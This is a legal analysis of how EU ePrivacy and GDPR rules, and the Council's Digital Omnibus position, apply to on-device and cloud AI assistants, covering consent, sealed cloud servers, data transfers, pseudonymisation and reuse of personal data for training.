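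Hanff argues that Google broke Article 5(3). The facts fit the rule well, since a four-gigabyte file that users had not requested stayed on the disk. An opt-out does not meet the standard in *Planet49*, and a help page published three months later could not inform earlier users. Google's better defence is that people who install a browser are also requesting its scam protection, and that the model is strictly necessary for that protection. But browsers protected people from scams before they contained language models, and Chrome's model also serves other purposes. Hanff's claim is a campaigner's legal argument, not a ruling. The same argument would apply to phones, which are also terminal equipment.

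Once the model is installed, any website with an encrypted connection can run it without asking for consent or notifying the user, according to TrendAI. The site can then receive the model's answer, which is close to the EDPB's example of a browser function whose results others can obtain. Hanff (2026) reported in October that about 30 of 100 leading English-language sites used Chrome's AI functions to recognise devices, for Google advertising, or both, without the consent that EU law requires. The post gives only the totals, so that share is less certain than the installation itself.

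#### A local model that reads messages

In the assistant example, the small model on the phone searches the owner's messages for the time of a dentist's appointment. Nobody outside the phone obtains anything, so on the interpretation in Mondaq there is no access. The assistant does store data, such as a search index, but the owner has requested an assistant that can find appointments, and it cannot do that quickly without an index.

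When the assistant sends the family holiday messages to the server, however, the phone maker gains access to information on the phone. Article 5(3) still allows this without consent if the owner asked for the dates and the messages sent are strictly necessary to suggest them. Sending the message about the illness would fail that test if the dates can be worked out without it, as would sending the whole inbox just because that is simpler to program. The owner's request must also be explicit. If the assistant notices by itself that a holiday is coming up and sends messages to the server to prepare suggestions, the phone maker would need the owner's consent first.

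#### An app that sends home a score

Suppose a lender moves its scoring model onto loan applicants' phones. The app reads the list of installed apps and the location history, computes a score and sends the lender only the score. The lender advertises this as private, which is true in the sense that the raw data never leave the phone.

Under the EDPB's passage on local processing, the lender has still gained access to information on the phone, because its software computed the score and sent it over the network, as designed. The lender would probably rely on the second exception, since the applicant requested a loan and a loan needs a credit check. But lenders can check credit from bank transactions and declared income, so the list of installed apps is useful but not strictly necessary. The lender therefore needs consent, and the request must explain what the score is for and which data went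 into it. Consent may not be freely given if the lender turns away everyone who declines, because one test under the GDPR is whether a company has made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need.

On-device processing therefore helps the lender comply with data minimisation, but the consent rule still applies. The dentist's appointment differs because the result goes to a different recipient.

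### Why a permission prompt is not consent

Android and iOS show a prompt when an app first wants to use, for example, the location, microphone or contacts. If the owner taps "Allow", the operating system gives the app access. This tap does not necessarily give the consent that Article 5(3) and the GDPR require, although it is an active choice that the owner can reverse later in the settings.

The main difficulty is that a permission gives an app access to a type of data without specifying a purpose, which consent must do. If an applicant gives the lending app access to the phone's location, the operating system lets the app use it to find the nearest branch, compute a credit score or sell advertising. One tap cannot be specific consent to all three. The prompt may also leave out who will receive the data, and it usually has no room for the information that people must receive before they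 consent. On iOS, the developer adds a short explanation to the prompt, which helps, but one sentence is rarely enough to explain a scoring model.

Many operations trigger no permission prompt. On Android, an app can obtain the list of installed apps by declaring this in its installation file. Google's store restricts which apps may do so, but the phone's owner is not asked. The operating system's own assistant may not need to ask as outside apps do. Article 5(3) still applies in both cases.

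European regulators have long taken this view. In a 2013 opinion on smartphone apps, the EDPB's predecessor, a joint working party of data protection authorities, told developers to ask for consent before an app starts to read or store information on the device. It wanted separate consent for each type of data, including location, contacts and messages, and warned that consent does not justify excessive processing. The CNIL's September 2024 recommendations on mobile apps also distinguish a permission, which controls technical access, from consent, which depends on the purpose. The EDPB similarly says that reading a value through an operating system's interface still requires consent.

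Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission through a standard Apple window before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had set up this system. The authority objected partly because app publishers could not rely on Apple's window to meet their legal duties, so they had to show their own consent request as well.

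An app may also need a system permission when it does not need consent. A navigation app has to show the location prompt, but it needs no consent under Article 5(3) to use the location for a route that the owner has requested. Where consent is required, a developer can obtain it validly on a screen that clearly explains the purposes before the system prompt appears. The operating system then enforces the owner's answer to the prompt. If the owner agrees on the developer's screen but taps "Don't allow" at the prompt, the app has to accept the refusal.

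### What the Council's position would change

The Commission proposed moving most of the terminal equipment rule into the GDPR. Article 5(3) would no longer have applied to information on a natural person's device if it was personal data or led to the processing of personal data. An AI model file might then have stayed under the ePrivacy Directive while the messages the model reads came under the GDPR. According to a note from the Council of the EU, some member states had serious concerns about the move by February 2026, though more of them liked the idea of new exceptions for counting audiences and for security.

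The governments' October position keeps a single rule in the ePrivacy Directive for all information. EDRi (2026) had asked for this in March, arguing that it prevents harm at the moment of access and avoids disputes over which law applies. The governments' text (ST 14756/26) lists six purposes for which a company could store or read information without consent: transmitting a communication, providing a service that the user has requested, counting the audience of the company's own service, measuring media audiences, keeping a service or device secure, and measuring adverts that match the content of a page. In *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, Rijo (2026) notes that the Commission never proposed the last one.

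None of the six purposes is specific to AI. Installing a model, or collecting users' requests in order to improve one, would need consent unless it fell under one of them or EU or national law allowed it. The Commission would have accepted access that is "necessary" for a listed purpose, while the Council requires it to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" that purpose. The word "solely" is awkward for general-purpose models, which companies install because they can do many things. A model that detects scams and also rewrites emails, for example, is not solely related to security.

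An earlier draft of the Council's position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) of 22 June, explains how governments were thinking about security updates. A company could install one without consent only if:

- the update was strictly necessary, proportionate and packaged separately;
- it did not change how the software worked;
- the user was told in advance each time; and
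- the user could turn off automatic installation.

A phone update that delivers an AI assistant together with security fixes would fail the first two conditions. Chrome's download, as Hanff described it, would also fail them if Google relied on the security exception, because the file came without notice and added functions. The June text is not the final mandate, and these conditions are in a recital, which does not itself impose duties.

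The exception for requested services would remain the important one for assistants. In the June draft, it covered a service's "functionality", such as remembering a user's language, settings and choices, or helping to fill in forms. This would make it easier to store an assistant's preferences on the phone, but the user would still have to request the service.

The exception for counting audiences could relax the consent rule. The provider of a cloud assistant could probably measure how many people use it without asking for their consent, as long as it turned the data into anonymous totals. Under the June recital, the provider could not use the underlying data for profiling or combine them with data from other services. EDRi wanted firmer technical limits on the new exceptions, including short storage periods and a ban on persistent identifiers.

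The Council would also limit repeated requests for consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that a company would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again. The June draft had set the wait at six months. If the limit applied to assistants as it does to websites, an owner who refused to let an assistant send messages to a server could not be asked again for that purpose every time the phone restarted.

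## What changes when the data go to a cloud model

When the owner in the assistant example asks for holiday dates that suit everybody, the small model on the phone cannot handle the request, so the phone sends copies of the family's messages to a cloud model. The phone maker is the controller for this step and needs a contract with the cloud company, a notice for the people concerned, adequate security on the servers, and a lawful way to transfer any data outside the EU.

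### The contract and the notice

The cloud company is the phone maker's processor. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller may only use processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the two must have a written contract. It describes the data, the people concerned and the length of the arrangement, and obliges the cloud company to:

- process the data only on the phone maker's documented instructions;
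- hold its staff to confidentiality and secure the data;
- hire further processors only with the phone maker's authorisation and on the same terms;
- help with people's requests, data breaches and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data when the service ends; and
- allow audits and supply the information that proves compliance.

The clause on further processors matters more for AI than for plain storage, because companies that run models often rent their chips or buildings from others. In an October 2024 opinion, the EDPB advised controllers to have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available.

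A processor that starts using the data for purposes it has chosen itself, for instance by training its own model on the requests, becomes a controller for that use. Some phones also send difficult questions to another company's chatbot. If that company answers under its own terms and decides what happens to the conversation, it is a controller from the start. The phone's owner then has two companies to deal with, although the screen may look much the same.

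When the phone maker collects the data, Article 13 requires it to tell the owner who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive them, whether they will leave the EU and how long it will keep them. The cloud company counts as a recipient. The Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026 would excuse some controllers from most of this notice, but not those that process large amounts of personal data, so the phone maker would still have to give it.

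Article 14 covers the relatives because the phone maker gets their messages from the owner's phone rather than from them. A controller normally has at most a month to inform such people. An exception applies if informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then protect them in other ways, including by making the information public. A phone maker that does not know who the relatives are will rely on this exception. The relative whose illness comes up in the messages will probably learn of the processing only by reading the privacy policy for the owner's phone.

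### Security on the server

Article 32 requires both companies to choose security measures that fit the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It lists encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing as examples. *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) followed the theft of data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate.

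Ordinary encryption does not protect the messages while an AI model on the server processes them. The phone can encrypt them for transit and the server can encrypt them on its disks, but the model needs readable text. For a short time, the messages are therefore unencrypted in the server's memory, where an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's rights could copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while they are being processed. According to the EDPS's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), it could stop hackers, other customers and the cloud company itself from getting at health or financial data during processing, and it contributes to data protection by design. Cost and slower performance have limited its use so far. But Article 32 of the GDPR refers to the state of the art, and the large technology companies now offer the technique. A phone maker that sends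 millions of people's private messages to ordinary servers may therefore find this increasingly hard to justify.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of attacks and defences. According to the review, running a model locally reduces exposure to attacks over the network, but the device remains a target, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed the isolation that protects models on it. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, such as inputs made to mislead a model, and the review found no papers on defences against these.

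If data leak, Article 33 gives the controller 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. The Council's May text would keep the 72-hour deadline but require notification only where a high risk is likely.

### How a sealed server system works

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates data and code from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's management software. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. A remote user can check the signature before sending any data.

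Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which applies this idea to AI requests from its devices, in 2024. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. In Apple's published design, a request like the one about the holiday passes through these steps:

1. The phone chooses the messages and writes the request. The sealed system plays no part in this.
2. The phone receives the attestations and public encryption keys of several servers. It compares each server's software measurement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, with a public log of releases.
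3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can open it. Other machines on the route, such as those that share out the work, cannot read it.
4. A relay that another company runs forwards the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The accompanying credential proves that the device may use the service without revealing whose it is, so an attacker would struggle to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.
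5. A server decrypts the request in memory, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
6. The server discards the request. Administrators have no remote login that would let them look inside, and the server can only log information of approved kinds. The keys to its working storage disappear when it restarts.

Google's system works similarly. The phone checks what software the servers are running before it opens an encrypted channel to them. Outside relays hide the phone's internet address, and the servers keep the request only as long as they need it to answer. Google runs its models on its own AI chips and uses AMD's memory encryption on the ordinary processors beside them.

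The promise not to keep requests has become harder to state as assistants hold longer conversations. Apple's design for such conversations keeps an encrypted cache between questions. Chung and Badhe note that the servers cannot read this cache until the phone supplies the keys again, but they want it included in any inventory of stored data. The GDPR's storage limitation principle also supports including it, since somebody still has to decide when the cache is deleted.

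### What outsiders can check

Apple makes its server software available to researchers, with a virtual research environment for running it on a Mac. Researchers can check whether a release behaves as Apple describes, and the phone checks that the servers run a release in the public log, but each check is of little use without the other.

Chung and Badhe describe the limits of each piece of evidence. Attestation establishes which software handled a request, but not whether the request needed those messages. The research environment provides evidence only once somebody runs an experiment in it. Ernst & Young's examination for the year to 30 April 2026 covered Apple's controls over how it prepares servers for service, but not the behaviour of the AI service.

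For Google's system, the main outside evidence at launch was a review by the security firm NCC Group. The reviewers found that the timing of traffic through the relay could be used to identify users in certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group also found flaws in the attestation mechanism, some of which could interrupt the service. Overall, it judged that Google had limited the exposure of user data well, except in the case where Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it.

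The EDPS points out that trust in a sealed system starts with the hardware manufacturer, whose firmware certifies everything above it, and that such systems generally give poor protection against supply-chain tampering or sophisticated physical attacks. They are also weak against side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from things like timing or power use. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's sealed environments using equipment that cost under $1,000 and was fitted between the memory and the processor. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a data centre's operator has but an outside hacker rarely would. Chip makers generally exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

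The seal protects people from a rogue administrator or an intruder, and the public log makes it hard to change the software secretly. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so people still have to trust that it has not built a way around its own hardware, and that the phone, which also runs Apple's software, performs the checks.

### Sending the messages outside the EU

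Chapter V of the GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only on certain grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, a contract template from the Commission. Article 49 also allows transfers with a person's explicit consent, but the EDPB treats this as an exception for particular situations. Consent is therefore a poor basis for an assistant that people use all day, and the owner could not give it for the relatives.

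The rules on international transfers can apply even when the servers are in the EU, because the EDPB also regards remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there.

When a phone sends its owner's messages straight to the servers of a maker based outside the EU, this may still count as a transfer under EU law. The EDPB accepts that there is no transfer when people give their own data directly to a foreign company on their own initiative. But in 2024 the Dutch data protection authority rejected Uber's argument that it made no transfer because its app sent drivers' data directly to servers in the United States. The authority treated Uber's Dutch company, a joint controller, as the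 exporter and fined Uber €290 million. Uber contested the fine. If the owner doesn't choose when an assistant contacts the server, the assistant looks more like Uber's app than like a person filling in a form on a foreign website.

The adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed. Under the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment (2020), companies that rely on contractual clauses must check whether the destination's laws, particularly on surveillance, undermine those clauses. If they do, the company must add protection or stop the transfer.

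Encryption is an obvious additional safeguard, but an ordinary cloud model needs the data in readable form. In its recommendations on supplementary measures, the EDPB could think of no effective technical protection when a cloud provider needs readable data and the authorities' powers of access go too far.

The EDPS expects confidential computing to make it easier to comply with the transfer rules when the servers are in a country without an adequacy decision. The technique is meant to stop the operator from reading the messages, which would leave it with little to hand over to a government. But a government may be able to order the manufacturer to weaken that protection, and the safeguard then depends on whether anybody would notice. A public log helps people detect a change to the software but does little to reveal a change to the chips.

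### Are unreadable messages personal data?

A cloud company that can't read the messages may claim that it holds no personal data. The leading judgment on this question is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice delivered on 4 September 2025. After the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution in 2017, it invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the means of linking codes to names. According to PPC Land, the SRB's privacy statement did not mention Deloitte, and some of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

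The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying the people behind them. But according to the National Law Review, the duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too. The judgment concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

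The judgment gives the cloud company little help when it processes the data on an ordinary server. The phone maker can strip the account number from the request, but the messages still contain names, dates and family news. A model that can read the messages can identify people from them, and so can a person with access to the server.

The case is better when a separate cloud company holds the sealed server, because the company has only encrypted text and no key. The Court has previously treated a means of identification as unlikely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. A contract that forbids tampering, together with hardware that makes it difficult, might well meet that test. But the company has the machines in its own building and could attempt a physical attack, so the answer depends on how difficult such attacks are.

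The argument fails when the phone maker runs the sealed servers itself, as Apple and Google do. The maker chose the purpose of the processing and wrote the software that selected the messages, and the Court has held repeatedly that a company can be a controller without having access to the data. Sealing the servers is a strong security measure, but the GDPR still applies to the maker.

Even if a separate cloud company succeeds with its claim, the phone maker must still name it, or at least its category, as a recipient. It is less clear whether the two companies still need an Article 28 contract. The judgment concerned Deloitte, an independent valuer, and did not settle what happens to a processor that handles data it cannot read. A phone maker would be unwise to do without the contract, because a fault in the seal could then expose private messages to a company that has no duties towards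 the people in them.

The EDPB follows the Court's approach in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, published on 7 July 2026. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines would replace an opinion from 2014. The consultation ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026).

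### The pseudonymisation clause in the Council's text

The member states drafted a separate clause, Article 29a, in response to *EDPS v SRB* instead of accepting the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. The May text of the article allows controllers and processors to use pseudonymisation to reduce risks and help meet their obligations. It also repeats the existing test for identifiability, which counts means likely to be used "either by the controller or by another person".

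Under the clause, the EDPB would issue an opinion on the difficult question of when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. The EDPB's chair would have to request it within 12 months of the law entering into force. The opinion would not directly bind companies or authorities, according to an explanatory note that the Council of the EU circulated in April, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case. In June the Council's Presidency added to its draft a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to others.

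Under an accompanying recital, a controller or processor should consider its own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities", which differs from the article and is much closer to the Court's approach. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) welcomes that wording because it discourages regulators from counting purely hypothetical ways of identifying people, but objects that it appears only in a recital. The objection is fair, because a cloud company would want to rely on the recital, while a complainant would quote the words "by another person" from the article.

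This may explain why reports of the October position differ. White writes that governments kept the existing definition, while Rijo describes a relative definition backed by a new article. If the October wording resembles the May text, both descriptions are partly right. The assistant's cloud company would gain little from that wording, because its best argument would still be the Court's judgment.

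### What an audit of four components found

A sealed server protects the messages it receives but does not control which messages the phone sends. Chung and Badhe scored that choice, among other things, when they compared the makers' public documents. They used 24 sources and defined which functions they were judging for each component, so that a good score for a model would not be taken as a good score for the whole assistant.

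They rated five kinds of control from 0 to 3. A 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing. A 1 means a general promise or a coarse limit, a 2 a control designed for the specific feature, and a 3 an enforced control backed by test results. Where the documents did not answer an important question, they recorded the control as undetermined, so that missing information did not count as a missing control.

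| Control | Foundation Models (on the phone) | Private Cloud Compute (cloud) | AICore and Gemini Nano (on the phone) | Recall (on the computer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on which data the component uses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on mixing contexts and drawing inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of outside tools and remote routes | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
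| Accountability and user control | undetermined | 1 | undetermined | 1 |

Apple's cloud service scored at least as well as its on-device model on every control that received a number for both, but this does not show that the cloud is more private. Chung and Badhe warn against using the scores as a ranking, since the same number can stand for quite different controls. For example, Private Cloud Compute received a 2 for a specified design for not keeping requests, while Recall received a 2 for an inventory of what it stores and rules on how long it keeps it. The record for Foundation Models also covers only the 2025 version. No product could realistically have scored a 3, because that would have required test evidence missing from the public documents.

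The row on tools and remote routes is the most revealing for the assistant example, but it is undetermined for all four components because their documents are unclear about notice to users. Apple lets people export a report of requests sent to its servers, but this does not replace warning them before their data are sent.

The scoring had only a light check. One of the two authors and a colleague at Google, who was not an author, rated the components separately, using a guide that the author had written. They agreed on 19 of 20 ratings, but twelve of those ratings were in rows where every product got the same result, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable. They disagreed only on accountability for Google's AICore, which the author rated 1 and the colleague left undetermined. The final table uses the colleague's rating.

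Chung and Badhe conclude that local processing determines where a computation happens, but does not show that the use of the information is justified. Using a sealed server does not show this either. In the holiday example, Apple's seal would keep the message about the illness from Apple's staff, but the phone would have sent it unnecessarily.

To resolve the undetermined row, Chung and Badhe ask companies to publish what triggers each notice, who receives it and when, and what kind of data are being sent and where. They then ask for records from real runs showing that the notices appeared. Such records would also make it easier for a phone maker to prove to a data protection authority that it had told the owner about sending data to the cloud.

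## Purpose limits on reusing personal data

After the phone maker's servers answer the question about the family holiday, the maker may still hold a copy of the relatives' messages, unless it uses a sealed system that discards each request. Engineers might want to use that copy to find out why the assistant suggested the wrong week, researchers to train a better model, and the sales department to choose advertisements. Under the GDPR, whether each use is allowed depends on why the maker collected the messages.

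### The rule and the compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes.

Controllers have a reason to describe the original purpose broadly, but the purpose must be "specified". In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities listed "improving users' experience" among the purposes that are usually too vague. A phone maker that tells owners it reads their messages "to provide and improve our services" therefore gains little freedom to reuse them.

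A new purpose can differ from the old one and still be compatible with it. If the person consents to the new purpose, or if a law provides for it in order to protect certain public interests, the controller may go ahead even if the two are incompatible. In all other cases it must apply the test in Article 6(4), which lists five factors:

- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
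- the nature of the data, particularly whether they include special category data;
- the possible consequences for those people; and
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The article's list of factors is open-ended and gives them no weights. According to Recital 50, a controller that passes the test needs no separate legal basis for the new purpose, although lawyers disagree about how much legal force a recital has. The controller must still inform people of the new purpose before processing their data for it.

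The Court of Justice applied the test in its October 2022 judgment in *Digi* (C-77/21). After a server fault in April 2018, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It corrected the fault but kept the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the test database and told the company, and Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints.

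The Court held that purpose limitation does not prevent a company from copying customer data into a database for testing and correcting errors, as long as this is compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility requires a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, and the facts suggested one. Faults in a subscriber database can damage customers' service, so customers would hardly be surprised that the company uses their data to fix those faults. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Digi had kept its copy for almost a year and a half, and the Court held that the principle of storage limitation forbids a company to keep a test copy longer than the tests and repairs require.

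### Three reuses of the holiday messages

In the assistant example, the original purpose is to answer the owner's question about dates. The people concerned are the owner and all the relatives whose messages the phone sent.

#### Correcting errors

Suppose the assistant proposes a week when an aunt had written that she would be abroad. The owner reports the mistake, and an engineer opens the request to see what went wrong.

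The link between the purposes is as close as in *Digi*, since the repair serves the feature the owner was using. The context is less favourable because the aunt, unlike Digi's customers, may never have bought anything from the company reusing her data. She wrote to a relative and would not expect an engineer to read her message. The data are private correspondence, and one message mentions an illness that has nothing to do with the fault. The consequences are slight if the engineer only adjusts the software. The maker can add safeguards by replacing the names, letting very few staff see the request and deleting it after the repair.

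This reuse is probably compatible for the messages that caused the mistake. It is much harder to defend for the message about the illness, or for an archive of everyone's requests that the maker keeps in case some turn out to be faulty.

#### Training a model

If the maker adds a year of such requests to the training data for its next model, it can argue that owners benefit because later versions will answer similar questions better. That link is real for a small model that only recognises dates, but weak for a general model that will also write code and advertising copy for strangers.

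The owner who asked for dates did not expect to contribute to a product that the maker sells to others. A year of family messages will also contain a great deal about health, religion, relationships and children. Language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them to other users. Filtering out names, removing duplicates and testing the model for memorised text reduce this risk but do not remove it. A company also cannot delete a passage from a finished model as easily as Digi could have deleted its test database.

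Training a general model on these messages is therefore probably incompatible with the original purpose, so the maker needs consent. The owner can consent to the use of their own words, but not the aunt's.

#### Choosing advertisements

Finally, the maker infers from the messages that the family wants to go hiking in July and shows the owner hotels in the Alps. The only link between the two purposes is that both involve a holiday.

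On context, the Court held in *Meta Platforms* (2023) that people using a free social network cannot reasonably expect its operator to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. The ruling concerned legitimate interests, but reasonable expectations also matter to the compatibility test. Private messages to relatives are more sensitive than most social network activity, and the message about the illness could lead to medical adverts on a screen that the whole family sees. Pseudonymisation is little help when the aim is to show an advert to a particular person. This reuse is clearly incompatible.

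### A stricter view for data read from a device

Under the EDPB's guidelines on connected vehicles, the maker could not use the compatibility test. In the EDPB's view, a company that reads data from a device under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, either with consent or under an exception, may reuse those data only with new consent or on the basis of a specific law. Otherwise, a company could read information without consent because a service needs it, and then use it for a purpose for which Article 5(3) would have required consent.

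The guidelines are about cars, but phones are also terminal equipment, so the same reasoning applies. If it is right, the maker needs the owner's consent even to correct errors, unless the correction is strictly necessary for the service the owner requested. *Digi* does not settle this, because the company already had the data on its own servers and did not read them from customers' devices. A cautious maker would add a button for reporting a faulty answer to its engineers and show the owner which messages the report will include. That covers the owner's consent, but the maker still has to justify processing the relatives' messages under the GDPR.

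### When the data never leave the phone

The EDPS illustrates on-device AI with a fictional character, Alice, whose bed monitors her vital signs and adjusts its temperature and firmness. After a bad night, the bed emails her readings to the vendor and recommends a new mattress. Alice receives a copy and learns for the first time what the bed records. Local processing kept her data private only until the software used them to sell mattresses.

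Personal data can be put to a new purpose without leaving the phone. The assistant's search index is stored there so that the owner can find appointments. An update could let the phone use that index to list the owner's interests and choose adverts locally, so that the maker never sees the list. Google built a related system for Chrome and Android, called Topics, which worked out people's interests on their own devices, and abandoned it in 2025. Choosing adverts locally would be considerably more private than sending messages to an advertising server, but the software would still be using private messages to sell things, which the owner never asked for.

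The case for treating the maker as a controller is also stronger here than in the photo example, because the adverts serve the maker's business. But if the maker was not a controller for the index before the update, it cannot strictly be "reusing" data that it had collected. The update would be its first processing of the data, so it would need its own legal basis and could not rely on the owner's earlier purpose.

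### Is federated learning a new purpose?

Google added federated learning to its phone keyboard, Gboard, in 2017. Each phone trains the shared model on what its owner has typed, and Google's server averages the changes the phones send back.

The keyboard stores what people type to help them finish their sentences. Training a model for everybody is a different purpose, even though the training happens on the phone. The maker's argument that it is not a controller is also weak, because the maker decides what the phones learn from and when, and wants the improved model for its own product.

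The new purpose has a good chance of being compatible if the model does the same narrow job. Improving word suggestions is closely linked to providing them, and training on the phone is itself a safeguard, though an imperfect one. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that they could reconstruct images and sentences from the changes that a model computes when it trains on them. Secure aggregation and differential privacy make such attacks much harder. Secure aggregation is a form of encryption that lets the server read only the sum of many phones' changes, and differential privacy adds random noise. A single phone's unprotected changes may well be personal data, while a noisy sum from thousands of phones probably isn't. The case for compatibility is much weaker if the phones use typing history to train an unrelated general model.

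Reusing data for a compatible purpose still requires consent in most cases. When the maker's software computes model changes on the phone and sends them to a server, it accesses information on a device under the EDPB's reading of Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. The exception for requested services does not apply, because the owner can type without helping to train the next model.

### Legitimate interests as a basis for training

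Companies that train AI on personal data often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB how a company can show that this basis is appropriate. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test. It does not address whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, so a company that wants to reuse data from its own service has to assess that separately.

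1. The company must identify a legitimate interest. It has to be lawful, clearly and precisely worded, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example. A better assistant would pass, but "future AI products" would probably be too speculative.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. The company has to ask whether it would achieve the aim and whether a less intrusive way exists, and the amount of data matters. The phone maker would have to explain why it needs millions of real family conversations when it could pay volunteers, write artificial ones or use federated learning.
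3. People's interests and fundamental rights must not override the company's interest. This is the balancing test, and it depends on the circumstances of each case.

The balancing depends heavily on what people reasonably expect. The EDPB suggests asking whether the data were public, what relationship the person has with the company, where the company obtained the data and under what privacy settings, and what else the model might be used for. Almost all of these factors weigh against the phone maker, because the messages were private, the relatives have no relationship with it, and a general model has many further uses.

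A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add mitigating measures, but these must go beyond what the GDPR requires. Securing its servers therefore does not help the maker pass. Leaving out every message written by anyone other than the owner might help, as might waiting a few weeks before training so that people can refuse without giving a reason.

In *Meta Platforms*, the Court of Justice considered a similar argument and doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data collection. In May 2025, however, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI models on posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. That case concerned public posts, and users could object or make their posts private, whereas people whose messages reach a server through someone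 else's phone have neither option.

The EDPB also considered the use of unlawfully trained models, which matters to phone makers that license models from others. If the model still contains personal data, the maker must carry out an appropriate assessment of whether its supplier trained it unlawfully, considering where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If the same company trains and uses the model, the effect of the unlawful training depends on the case. But if the company has made the model anonymous and can show that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect whether that operation is lawful.

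A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data by asking it questions, intentionally or not. This standard could be harder to meet for an on-device model than for a cloud model, because whoever has the phone has the model file and can examine it directly instead of sending questions to a server that limits and logs them.

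### The Digital Omnibus clauses on AI development

According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the Commission proposed two main clauses on AI. Article 88c covers legitimate interests as a ground for developing and operating AI, and Article 9(2)(k), with Article 9(5), covers special category data. Governments changed their minds about Article 88c twice.

In April 2026 the Council of the EU's Presidency, then held by Cyprus, dropped the article. According to the Council's explanatory note, the Presidency thought the article added no certainty because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI companies can rely on legitimate interests. It also thought the article would put a single technology into a technology-neutral law and, by singling out one legal basis, might weaken companies' responsibility for choosing the right one. The Commission had included an unconditional right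 to object, which the Presidency thought hard to put into practice for AI. The Presidency also pointed out that the GDPR mentions direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest only in its recitals.

Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that the idea soon returned as new language in the compromise text of 21 May. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), from September, complains that a recital gives businesses too little certainty and invites different interpretations across member states. The Irish Presidency's draft, which leaked that month, again contained a full article, now numbered 88bis. Ambassadors considered a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, according to Rijo, and agreed on a revised text two weeks later.

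As KIberblick describes it, Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for developing and operating AI. They would still have to pass the balancing test, which is part of that legal basis. Safeguards and the ordinary right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever the legal basis. This right to object is weaker than the one in the Commission's version, because a person must normally give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can sometimes refuse.

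The special category clause is narrower. It covers sensitive data that a company did not set out to collect but that end up in an AI system and remain there. If the company finds such data, it must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

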